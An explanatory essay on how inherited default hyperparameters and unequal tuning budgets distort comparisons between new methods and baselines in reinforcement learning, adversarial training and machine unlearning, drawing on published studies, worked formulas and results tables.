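# How Benchmark Default Settings Bias Comparisons of AI Safety Methods

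## What a default is and what it assumes

Research on AI safety produces methods for training or modifying AI systems so that they cause less harm, such as training a robot controller to avoid collisions or removing a language model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. To show that a new method is useful, researchers run it alongside older ones and compare the scores. Each method has settings that someone must choose before training starts, and for the older methods researchers often take these from a software library, a benchmark or an earlier paper. Settings taken from such sources are called defaults. When they suit one method better than another, part of the difference in scores comes from the settings, and a reader cannot tell from the results table how large that part is.

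Suppose a small simulated robot has to cross a room to its charger without knocking over vases. A *method* is a procedure for training the robot's controller. To find out whether a new method beats an older one, the *baseline*, its inventor runs both on a *benchmark*, a published collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them (perhaps twenty rooms, with a point for each safe arrival). The controller is a neural network, and its *architecture* is the network's shape, such as two layers of 64 units. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network. *Hyperparameters* are other numbers, set before training begins, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment goes) and the batch size (how many stored experiences each adjustment draws on). A *configuration* is one full choice of architecture and hyperparameters. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run,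 such as the network's starting state, so runs that differ only in seed show how much the score varies by chance. The *setting* is everything around the method: the rooms, the objective, the length of training and the available compute.

Many safety methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the *reward*. The robot might gain 1 for reaching the charger and lose 1 for each vase. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, but each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%, so a robot 100 steps from the charger has almost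 no reason to go there. Choosing a discount factor therefore involves an assumption about how long the task is.

### Where a default comes from

Software packages usually supply defaults intended to work across many tasks, but developers often choose them ad hoc, as Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl note in *Tunability* (2018). At best, someone tried several configurations on particular tasks, with a particular objective, training length and hardware, and kept the one that scored highest. If any of those conditions had been different, another configuration might have scored higher.

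Changing an algorithm's settings can reverse a comparison, as happened with Rainbow on Atari games. Rainbow adds several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the screen how much future reward each action is likely to bring. Researchers usually tested such agents over 200 million frames of play. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues proposed a shorter test of 400,000 frames, and their method SimPLe beat Rainbow on it. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the short test, without changing the algorithm, and beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues recount the episode in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) and add that one could call Rainbow's original values overtuned to long training and the new ones overtuned to short training. The retuned configuration got its own name, Data-Efficient Rainbow,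 and is now a common baseline.

Training length also affects whether changing a setting appears to matter. In *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro trained three agents designed for the short Atari test with several batch sizes. Batch size made little difference by the end of the short test, but smaller batches had a much clearer advantage after 30 million frames. Anyone who tuned on short runs would have seen no reason to change the batch size and would have used a poor value in longer runs.

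### How defaults travel

Deep reinforcement learning researchers typically either reuse hyperparameters from previous methods or tune them for the method they are proposing, according to Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues. They tend to reuse settings for the baseline and tune them for the new method.

The default DQN settings in Stable-Baselines3, a software library of reinforcement learning methods, come from two sources. According to a comment in *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*, most come from a 2015 *Nature* paper by Mnih and colleagues, who used them for Atari games. The learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) come from an older library. The comment mentions no search that covered the combination. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which DQN improved significantly when Adam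 replaced RMSProp, the optimizer used in the *Nature* paper.

Other values have changed without comment. The library's DQN starts learning after 100 steps and ends up acting at random 5% of the time. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper by Castro, Moitra and colleagues on another such library, lists 50,000 steps (200,000 frames) and 10% for the published agent. "DQN with default hyperparameters" may therefore mean quite different things depending on what the researcher installed.

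The documentation of the companion library, SB3-Contrib, is more explicit about the conditions behind its defaults. According to a comment in *Source code for sb3_contrib.qrdqn.qrdqn*, the values for QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN, come from the original paper and from tuning on Atari games. A user can still train the vase-avoiding robot with them.

Later comparisons take their default values from the libraries and first papers. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) compares a new way of reusing past experience with DQN. It runs the DQN baseline with the 2015 values. For the new method, the researchers tuned one hyperparameter at a time on a subset of the Atari games to find the best value for each. The inherited values came from the same family of games, so the mismatch may be mild, but the new method clearly received more tuning than the baseline.

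Copies of the same baseline also differ in their settings, so scores reported under one name can come from different configurations. A table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) lists the configurations that different papers reported for the same baselines. For TRPO, a standard method for training a policy directly, the batch size ranges from 5,000 to 25,000, and the network has two layers of 64 units in some papers and layers of 100, 50 and 25 in others. For DDPG, another standard baseline, one paper used layers of 400 and 300 units, while others used two layers of 64.

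*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned its base agents with Optuna, an automatic search tool, but ran the rival methods, which build a fairness objective into training, with values that their inventors had published in 2020. Whether this hurt the rivals' results much depends on how closely the 2020 tasks resemble the new ones. The base agents may have been tuned only lightly, since the DQN learning rate after tuning was 0.0001 in all three environments, the same as the default in Stable-Baselines3. Safety research also inherits values this way, for instance from the simulation library Brax in work on agents that must respect safety limits.

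### The tuning shortfall

How much does an inherited configuration distort a comparison? Write s(m, c, E) for the score of method m with configuration c in setting E, averaged over seeds, and best(m, E) for the highest score that m can reach in E with any configuration. The *tuning shortfall* is the gap between them:

g(m, c, E) = best(m, E) − s(m, c, E)

It is never negative, since no configuration can beat the best one. Now let n be the new method and b the baseline, each running with its own configuration in the same setting. Each score equals the method's best minus its shortfall, so the observed difference is

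s(n) − s(b) = [best(n) − g(n)] − [best(b) − g(b)] = [best(n) − best(b)] + g(b) − g(n)

Most readers want to know the last term, in square brackets. The other two terms are artefacts of tuning, and a results table shows only the sum of all three.

Suppose the new training method for the robot could reach 82 points and the baseline 85. The inventor tunes the new method well and it scores 81, a shortfall of 1. The baseline runs with Atari values and scores 73, a shortfall of 12. The table shows the new method ahead by 8 points, as the formula gives: −3 + 12 − 1 = 8. A better baseline ranks below the new method whenever the baseline's extra shortfall is larger than its true lead.

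If the same poor configuration had lowered each method's score by 12 points, the scores would have been 70 and 73, and the difference would have been the true one, −3. A bad default therefore distorts a comparison only when it hurts one method more than the other, and showing that a paper used untuned values does not by itself refute its ranking. Even when the difference is correct, each method's own results still reflect the bad default, so a statement such as "the baseline knocks over a vase in a quarter of its episodes" describes a badly configured baseline.

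There is good evidence that shortfalls are usually unequal. Probst and colleagues defined the same quantity, using prediction error instead of score, and called it "tunability". They estimated it for six common classification methods on 38 datasets, drawing on up to 500,000 experiments per method and fitting a model to predict the performance of untested configurations. They then computed better defaults from the data and tested them on datasets left out of the computation. The losses below are in AUC, a measure of classification quality on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

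| Method | Average loss with the package's default | Average loss with the computed default |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Comparing elastic net with random forest at their package defaults gives random forest an average advantage of 0.059. Better defaults roughly halve this advantage but don't remove it, because some methods depend more on tuning than others. These figures are averages over simple classification tasks, and the losses on individual datasets were much higher.

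A single inherited setting can also bias comparisons in reinforcement learning. The default batch size in Dopamine is 32, and researchers typically keep it when they propose new algorithms. Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro tested smaller values on 20 Atari games with three seeds per game. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 raised QR-DQN's score by about 50% but did not improve plain DQN's. The researchers traced the difference to the number of reward steps used in each update. Smaller batches helped agents that learn from several steps at once, whereas DQN learns from one. Comparing the two agents at batch size 32 therefore favours DQN, even though both use the same setting.

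Rankings can also change with the settings. Castro and colleagues ran four Atari agents with their published hyperparameters and again with the Dopamine library's uniform defaults, which its developers meant to be consistent and did not claim were optimal. On Space Invaders, the order of the agents appeared unchanged. On Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin with the published values, but IQN led with the defaults. The default runs also used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so the difference can't be attributed to the hyperparameters alone.

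The largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Omi, Bae and colleagues trained more than 160,000 agents from fixed records of past behaviour. They first ran the original code of several methods with the values its authors recommended, or with those for the most similar dataset, and then tuned the methods in their own software. After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ across 49 datasets. This is strong evidence that default settings fall further short of tuned performance for some methods than for others, but because the software changed too, it does not perfectly isolate the effect of tuning.

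Researchers cannot observe best(m, E) directly, so they estimate it by searching, and a short search can miss it. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren compared two approaches on each of 59 datasets: tuning every hyperparameter, and fixing one at a default computed from the other datasets while tuning the rest. For some hyperparameters, fixing the value did no meaningful harm, and sometimes it beat tuning everything with a limited number of tries. A well-chosen default can therefore be closer to a method's best than the result of a short search, and a method listed as "tuned" in a results table may still have a shortfall.

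### A reproducible number can still be unfair

Defaults help make a result reproducible, meaning that someone who reruns the code gets the same number. Anyone can load the public values, and with the seed fixed the run should repeat. This is partly why reproducibility is easy to confuse with fairness. A comparison is fair if the numbers show what each method can do in that setting. In the robot example, every laboratory that reran the baseline with Atari values would get about 73, which underrates the baseline by 12 points.

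Rendle, Zhang and Koren drew this distinction in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), after finding that well-known recommender baselines could score far better than years of papers had reported. They argued that rerunning the original authors' code is no evidence that anyone set the method up properly. They made the same point about statistical significance, which measures the variation within one setup, not whether the setup was any good.

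Reproducing a published score does not show that a baseline is well tuned. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) used published baseline values where they existed for a task, and retuned when there were none or when the published values failed to reproduce the original performance. That is more care than many baselines get, but under this rule a configuration that reproduced a mediocre score would not be retuned.

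Running more seeds does not help either, because every run uses the same configuration. Omi and colleagues compared variation between configurations with variation between seeds across 731 method-dataset pairs. Scores varied more between configurations in 92% of the pairs, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. The two kinds of variation were about equal only among the best quarter of configurations, so variation between seeds becomes the main concern only after tuning has brought a method close to its best.

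## How unequal tuning weakens a baseline

Someone who invents a method usually tries many configurations of it, partly in a formal search and partly while getting the code to work, but often tries only one configuration of the baseline. Trying more configurations and keeping the best raises a method's expected score, so the new method will tend to score higher even when the two are equally good. The size of this advantage can be calculated with elementary probability.

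### The expected best of n trials

A method's *tuning budget*, n, is the number of configurations that someone tries for it. Suppose each trial picks a configuration at random from the *search space* (the hyperparameters, and the ranges of their values, that the search may try), and call the resulting score V. The best of n scores is no higher than v only if every one of them is no higher than v. Since the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

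P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The chance that the best score is exactly v is the chance that it is at most v minus the chance that it is below v. Multiplying each possible score by its chance and adding up gives the expected best:

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers report the expected best score for a range of tuning budgets. For example, suppose a method's configurations score 40, 50 or 60 equally often. One trial gives 50 on average. With two trials, the best score is 60 with probability 5/9, 50 with probability 3/9 and 40 with probability 1/9, so the expected best score is 54.4.

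Now take two identical methods whose configurations score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5, spread along a bell curve.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 59.3 |
| 50 | 61.2 |

If two copies of the same method are labeled "new" and "baseline", and the "new" one gets fifty tuning trials while the baseline gets one, the results table shows an 11-point gap. The gap comes entirely from the baseline having less tuning. The gains from extra trials shrink quickly, so giving the baseline ten trials would remove about two thirds of the gap.

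Real searches differ from this example. A bell curve has no upper end, but a real method has a best configuration, so more trials eventually stop raising its best score. The 5-point spread is also invented. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 320 random configurations of one image classifier had an average accuracy of 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. People and adaptive search programs also learn from earlier trials, so they may find good configurations sooner than random draws would. The highest of fifty measured scores is usually due in part to a lucky seed. Rerunning the winning configuration with new seeds removes that part, and would remove the whole 11-point gap if luck accounted for all of the spread.

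The most important simplification is treating the baseline's default configuration as a random draw, which it rarely is. Suppose the default was the best of fifty configurations on another task, and let r be the correlation between configurations' scores on that task and on the new one. If both sets of scores follow the bell curve above and are jointly normal, the default's expected score on the new task is 50 + 11.2r. The baseline loses nothing if r = 1, trails an identical, freshly tuned method by 5.6 points if r = 0.5, and gains nothing from the earlier tuning if r = 0.

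Researchers have to estimate the curve for a real method from a limited number of trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the estimator in *Show Your Work* tends to give values that are too low, and derives an unbiased one.

Real methods also have curves of different shapes, so the budget alone can change which of two methods scores higher, which is called a *rank reversal*. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on a task of grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network overtook it with more. They also revisited published advice to leave a pretrained language model unchanged when using it for a new task. The advice held for search budgets of roughly six hours to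 a day, but with ten days, training the model further worked better.

### What happened when others retuned the baselines

The clearest evidence comes from image classification with small training sets. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight specialised methods with an ordinary network trained in the standard way. On each of six datasets, every method got the same number of tuning trials, either 100 or 250. The search covered the learning rate, the batch size, *weight decay* (which pulls a network's weights towards zero to discourage it from memorising the training data) and any hyperparameters specific to the method. The tuned baseline averaged 67.9% accuracy. Only one specialised method beat it, with 68.7%, and the next best reached 64.9%.

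Earlier papers had reported lower scores for the baseline in similar settings than it reached after tuning. Two papers had put it at 46.5% and 52.2% on a set of small photographs, where the tuned baseline reached 58.2%. A third had put it at 26.4% on a subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, where the tuned baseline reached 45.0%. The scores of the new methods from the same three papers changed much less. Two were about 0.5 and 2 points below the published figures, and one was about 5 points above. Unequal tuning would produce this pattern. With a typical default (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0001), the baseline scored about 46% on the small photographs, close to the lowest published figure.

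The new experiments did not exactly match the old ones, because the training samples differed and the new test set was slightly harder. The team could use only the network design of one method because they could not reconstruct its loss functions from the paper. Giving each method the same number of trials may also have helped the baseline a little, since it had fewer hyperparameters to search. None of these differences plausibly explains why the baseline was 18 points too low.

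A weak baseline score can stay in use for years if later papers copy it. Rendle and colleagues reran matrix factorization, a standard way to predict how people will rate films, on the MovieLens 10M benchmark. Papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for the Bayesian version, but the rerun gave 0.7633, slightly below 0.7634, the lowest error published for a new method. There were already signs of a problem in the published table, where two baselines, RSVD and Biased MF, had errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 despite being essentially the same method.

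Ordinary hyperparameter searches had not prevented this. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the search spaces were incomplete and that outsiders miss choices nobody lists as hyperparameters, such as whether to centre or shuffle the data. They contrast the benchmark with the Netflix Prize, where participants gained by improving old methods. Across successive reports, the error of plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985, in a contest where 0.01 counted as a large difference. The new MovieLens methods might also have improved with more tuning, so the rerun discredits the published ranking but does not establish the correct one.

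In reinforcement learning, a single inherited setting can severely weaken a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* includes tests of PPO, a successor to TRPO, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With two layers of 64 units in the policy network, PPO averaged a reward of 2,790 over five seeds. With layers of 400 and 300 units, sizes also used in other papers, it averaged 61. TRPO averaged 2,674 with the smaller network and 2,980 with the larger one. The larger network made PPO's policy change about 33 times as much per update, so PPO probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on each update. A researcher who copied the larger network and nothing else would have reported that PPO performs very poorly on Hopper.

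Differences in code also affect scores. With the same hyperparameters, three implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Ten runs of one TRPO configuration, split into two groups of five, gave significantly different averages by chance alone. Small gaps in these results are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, unlike a fall from 2,790 to 61. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a follow-up with more than 250,000 experiments, cites a study that attributed most of PPO's lead over TRPO to details of the code.

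Weak baselines are also a problem in research that uses machine learning to solve the differential equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers reporting that a learned solver beat a standard numerical one, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. This is a rate of unfair comparisons in one field, not a rate of untuned hyperparameters. Some papers used an inefficient numerical solver. Others timed a highly accurate numerical solver against a less accurate learned one, although a numerical solver can be made faster by accepting a less accurate answer. This second fault resembles an inherited default, because the numerical solver's resolution had often been chosen earlier to generate accurate training data. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines,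 concentrating on highly cited papers, and the baseline beat the learned solver in seven. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, still lists weak baselines among the field's problems and offers standard tests with hidden data.

These results describe practice up to about 2024. More recent checks suggest that the problem persists but does not invalidate every new method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 attempt to replicate seven papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. The replicators found that the papers had significantly underreported the models' scores before training. Prompt wording, limits on text length and misreading of the models' answers can all lower such scores, so training hyperparameters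 may not be the cause.

A test from October 2026 gave more mixed results. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) examined GraphLLM methods, which use large language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Podstawski tuned four baselines that need little computation, with 50 trials per search, and compared them with the best language-model result that three recent studies had reported on each of 24 tasks. One baseline, Correct & Smooth, classifies items by their word frequencies and then corrects the labels using neighbouring items. It trailed by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 tasks it was either ahead or no more than 3 points behind. Yet the published result was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where significance could be tested, and on data from Reddit it led by almost 11 points. Many of the gains therefore remained against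 a tuned baseline, though they were often small. The comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage because it sets one method against the best of several.

The released code and tables had other weaknesses. All 32 baseline scores in one part of a paper's main table were identical to those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that they had been taken from it. Another team's code chose the learning rate and weight decay that scored best on the test data. When Podstawski reconstructed that procedure for three simpler methods, it raised their scores by 0.3 points on average and by 0.91 at most, far less than the losses from poor tuning in the older replications.

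### How rarely papers describe baseline tuning

Papers seldom report how much tuning their baselines received. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences on using neural networks to find faults in programs. Of these, 73% discussed tuning their own model, but 78% gave no information about tuning the baselines, and 94% did not state the hyperparameter ranges searched for them. None listed the best hyperparameter values found for the baselines. Of the 36 papers with accessible code, three quarters left out the baselines' code.

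Mukhtar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it. But they point out that tuning several neural networks on several datasets can take days or weeks, and that it would be odd to do so much work and not mention it. Documentation was also poor for the new models, with only four papers giving the best values. The 78% is therefore an upper limit on neglect of baseline tuning in one field between 2019 and 2022. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) includes "selective tuning of algorithms" among 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions.

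### Adversarial training

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by generating altered images during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the percentage of attacked test images that the classifier labels correctly, and *clean accuracy* is the percentage for unaltered ones.

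By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the hyperparameters behind 21 defences tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data. To see whether weight decay mattered, the team trained one network with plain adversarial training and changed only that setting. They measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack and with AutoAttack, a tougher combination of four attacks.

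| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Robust accuracy under the ten-step attack differs by more than 7 points between the lowest and highest weight decay values, while clean accuracy hardly changes. With too little weight decay, the network learns faster at first but starts to overfit earlier, which mainly reduces accuracy on attacked images. Someone who tuned the baseline for clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer a weight decay of 0.0005.

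Seven points is a large difference in this field, and the team judged that it could outweigh the gain from a proposed improvement. They compared the plain method with TRADES, a leading variant that balances clean and robust accuracy, using the same network for both. Under AutoAttack, TRADES won by 50.94 to 48.72 when both used a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 53.83 to 52.19 when both used 0.0005. Its lead was about 2 points in each case, but it would have been 5.1 points if only TRADES had received the better value, and TRADES would have lost by 1.3 points if only the plain method had received it.

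In benchmarks, the plain method with early stopping matched nearly all the later improvements, including TRADES. This was puzzling because the TRADES code also stopped training early. Pang and colleagues found that the TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the study that championed early stopping used 0.0005, and that the two setups differed in two smaller ways. When they retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay, it surpassed the best comparable models on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

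Because papers used different weight decay values, comparing methods by scores copied from earlier papers also meant comparing weight decay settings, and this error could favour either side. The inconsistent values are not evidence that anyone tuned their own defence harder than its rivals.

Later researchers partly adopted the remedy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses values common in the field for weight decay (0.0005) and batch size (128), but its main experiments take the rival methods' own hyperparameters, such as the weight TRADES puts on robustness, from the original papers. The asymmetry is clearer in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), where the researchers ran MART, one of the baselines, with the value its inventors recommended but chose the new method's constants by rule of thumb, with different values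 for different variants and datasets. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) goes further towards equal treatment, with separate hyperparameter searches for the baseline and the main rival method. But when the researchers added components to that rival, they reused the values found for the version without them.

More tuning can also mislead if the test is too easy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES sometimes looks much more robust under a standard attack during validation than under AutoAttack. Small batches, high learning rates and a low weight on robustness made this more likely. A large search that picks the winner by the easier attack could therefore select a configuration because that attack overestimates its robustness, and a bigger tuning budget would make this more likely.

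A weight decay of 0.0005 is not a safe value everywhere either. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports a test of weight decay on networks that had no adversarial training. Against attacks developed on another network, robust accuracy was 41% with a weight decay of 0.000004 and 1% with 0.00008. Raising weight decay to the larger value improved clean accuracy from 87% to 94%, and robust accuracy against attackers who probe the network with repeated queries from 26% to 34%. The 41% may be partly luck, since the weight decays tested on either side of 0.000004 gave 27% and 18%, but the best weight decay still clearly depended on the kind of attack.

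### Do authors simply know their own method best?

Researchers can tune methods unequally even when they try their best with all of them, because they understand their own method better and find good values for it quickly. The experiment by Anand and colleagues supports the premise that skill affects tuning results. They gave 31 people up to two hours to tune the same network on the same images. People with more months of deep learning experience reached higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.60) and needed fewer tries. Even within the most experienced group, accuracy differed by as much as 5 points. The experiment covered one task with few participants, and because the organisers hid the network's design, it measured general skill. Familiarity with a particular method would presumably help further.

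Inexperience with a baseline explains the bias but does not reduce it. A baseline's shortfall widens the gap between methods just as much when it comes from inexperience as when it comes from neglect. If anything, differences in skill make the problem harder to fix, because a method's inventor gets more out of ten tuning trials than someone new to the method. Equal tuning budgets would then still leave the baseline further below its best performance than the new method.

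A baseline's published values already reflect its inventors' expertise, but only in the setting where they worked. How much of that expertise carries over to another setting depends on the correlation r in the calculation above. For example, the defaults that lowered results by 12 points on small photographs were reasonable values for large datasets.

Ease of tuning is a real merit. If a method works well after three tries and its rival needs fifty, many users should prefer the first. But a method that is easier to tune does not necessarily score higher, and an inventor's quick success with their own method is poor evidence that it is easy to tune. Testing ease of tuning would require people who invented neither method.

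## Why giving every method the same configuration is not neutral

Training every method with the same configuration is fair only if all the methods work best in roughly the same range of values. Many benchmark designers adopt this rule for fairness, because it prevents anyone from tuning a favourite more than its rivals. But if the methods work best at different values, the choice of configuration may determine which method wins, usually without the designers realising it.

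### Two curves over the learning rate

As the learning rate increases, a method's score usually rises to a peak and then falls. If the rate is too low, training ends before the network has changed enough, and if it is too high, each adjustment overshoots and the network gets worse. Suppose method A peaks at 70 points with a learning rate of 0.00001, and method B peaks at 80 points with 0.0001. For simplicity, assume each method loses 15 × d² points, where d is the distance, in powers of ten, between the learning rate used and the method's best rate.

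| Shared learning rate | Method A | Method B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 55 | 20 | A ahead by 35 |
| 0.00001 | 70 | 65 | A ahead by 5 |
| 0.0001 | 55 | 80 | B ahead by 25 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 65 | B ahead by 55 |

The curves cross at a rate of about 0.000015. B is 10 points better when each method runs at its best, but A wins if both methods use the same rate and that rate is below the crossing. A shared rate of 0.001 gets the order right but makes B's lead more than five times too large. Using the same configuration doesn't make the tuning shortfalls equal, since at 0.00001 A's shortfall is 0 and B's is 15.

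One shared value, about 0.00003, does give the right answer. It is halfway between the two peaks, so each method loses 3.75 points and B leads by 10. This works only because the peaks are equally wide. The benchmark designer would also have to search for both peaks to find the halfway point, and sharing a value was meant to avoid that search.

### Why unlearning methods peak in different places

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as a user's photographs or instructions for making a weapon. The cleanest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but this takes too much compute for large models, so researchers modify the trained model. They use a *forget set* of examples the model should lose and a *retain set* of examples it should keep. Methods are scored on both sets, because a method that wrecks the whole model also achieves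 perfect forgetting.

Unlearning is a hard case for shared configurations because its methods have very different loss functions, the quantities that training minimizes. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimizing log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set. Log p has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering p for as long as it runs.

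Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a software library and benchmark for unlearning language models, give its loss on the forget set in a form equivalent to

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is p divided by its value before unlearning, and β is a hyperparameter. Differentiating this gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β at 0.5, once p has fallen to 1% of its original value, the multiplier is 0.18. A learning rate that suits NPO late in training may therefore be far too high for gradient ascent.

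Other methods differ even more:

- KL Min uses gradient ascent on the forget set and adds a penalty when the model's outputs on the retain set drift from the original ones.
- IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, which is ordinary training on new answers.
- RMU changes the model's internal activity. It steers the activity that forget examples produce towards a random target and holds the activity for retain examples near its original state. The target is fixed, so the push weakens as the model approaches it.

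Some optimizers, including Adam, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying a loss by ten makes little difference. Even with these optimizers, methods still differ in how far the model has to move and in whether training slows down by itself.

### A reversal between two learning rates

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the shared-range assumption on models that handle both images and text. The paper first examined how eight earlier benchmarks for such models chose hyperparameters, using the released code where a benchmark's paper lacked this information. Five benchmarks used one configuration for every method, two chose values for each method, and one did not list its values. The count may be off by one, because the table lists PEBench among the benchmarks that chose values for each method, while the introduction cites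 it as an example of sharing.

The team then built their own benchmark, GEMMU, in which models must forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits they learned about in their original training. The score is average performance on the retain set minus average performance on the forget set, measured on examples the unlearning method has not seen. A model that loses both kinds of knowledge equally scores about zero.

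On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, the ranking of KL Min and RMU depended on the learning rate they shared. At 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, with nothing else changed, KL Min won by a wide margin. Both rates are ordinary choices for a benchmark, but a paper using the lower one would have reported that KL Min doesn't work.

This is one pair of methods on one model with one seed, so we can't tell from it how often such reversals happen. But chance is unlikely to explain a method going from no effect to a wide lead. IDK was similarly sensitive in tests on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When the team tried to make the model forget fruits, only a learning rate of 0.0002 worked. Rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001 left its accuracy on one type of question about fruits essentially unchanged after eight passes through the data.

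### Nine methods after separate searches

Chew and colleagues then searched for a good configuration for each of nine methods. They tried four learning rates for eight of the methods, and for three of those eight they also tried three values of a method-specific hyperparameter. The ninth, MANU, removes neurons and has no learning rate, so they tried four removal ratios. The scores below are averages over the six measures they reported for each set.

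| Method | LLaVA: chosen rate | LLaVA: score (rank) | Qwen: chosen rate | Qwen: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | 0.00005 | 60.9 (1) | 0.00001 | 53.6 (2) |
| IDK | 0.0002 | 34.4 (2) | 0.0002 | 31.4 (3) |
| KL Min | 0.00005 | 34.0 (3) | 0.00002 | 0.6 (7) |
| SCRUB | 0.0001 | 31.1 (4) | 0.0001 | 59.0 (1) |
| RMU | 0.00005 | 17.9 (5) | 0.00005 | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | none | 4.2 (6) | none | 21.6 (5) |
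| LLMU | 0.00005 | 1.6 (7) | 0.00002 | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000001 | 0.0 (8) | 0.000002 | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | 0.00001 | −0.1 (9) | 0.00001 | −1.2 (9) |

GADiff and SCRUB are among the oldest and simplest methods here. GADiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB pulls the model's outputs away from the original ones on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. The newer MANU had beaten GADiff on MLLMU-Bench, one of the five benchmarks with a shared configuration. The different ranking on GEMMU may not be due to the shared configuration alone, because GEMMU also uses different knowledge and scores methods on unseen examples, and either change could have affected the order.

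Among the five methods that clearly worked on LLaVA, the chosen rates differ by a factor of four. Across all the methods, they range from 0.000001 to 0.0002, a factor of 200, but this overstates the disagreement because gradient ascent scored about zero even at its chosen rate, so its rate hardly matters. The search picked 0.00005 for three of the five working methods, so sharing that value would have suited those three, but it would have been risky for IDK.

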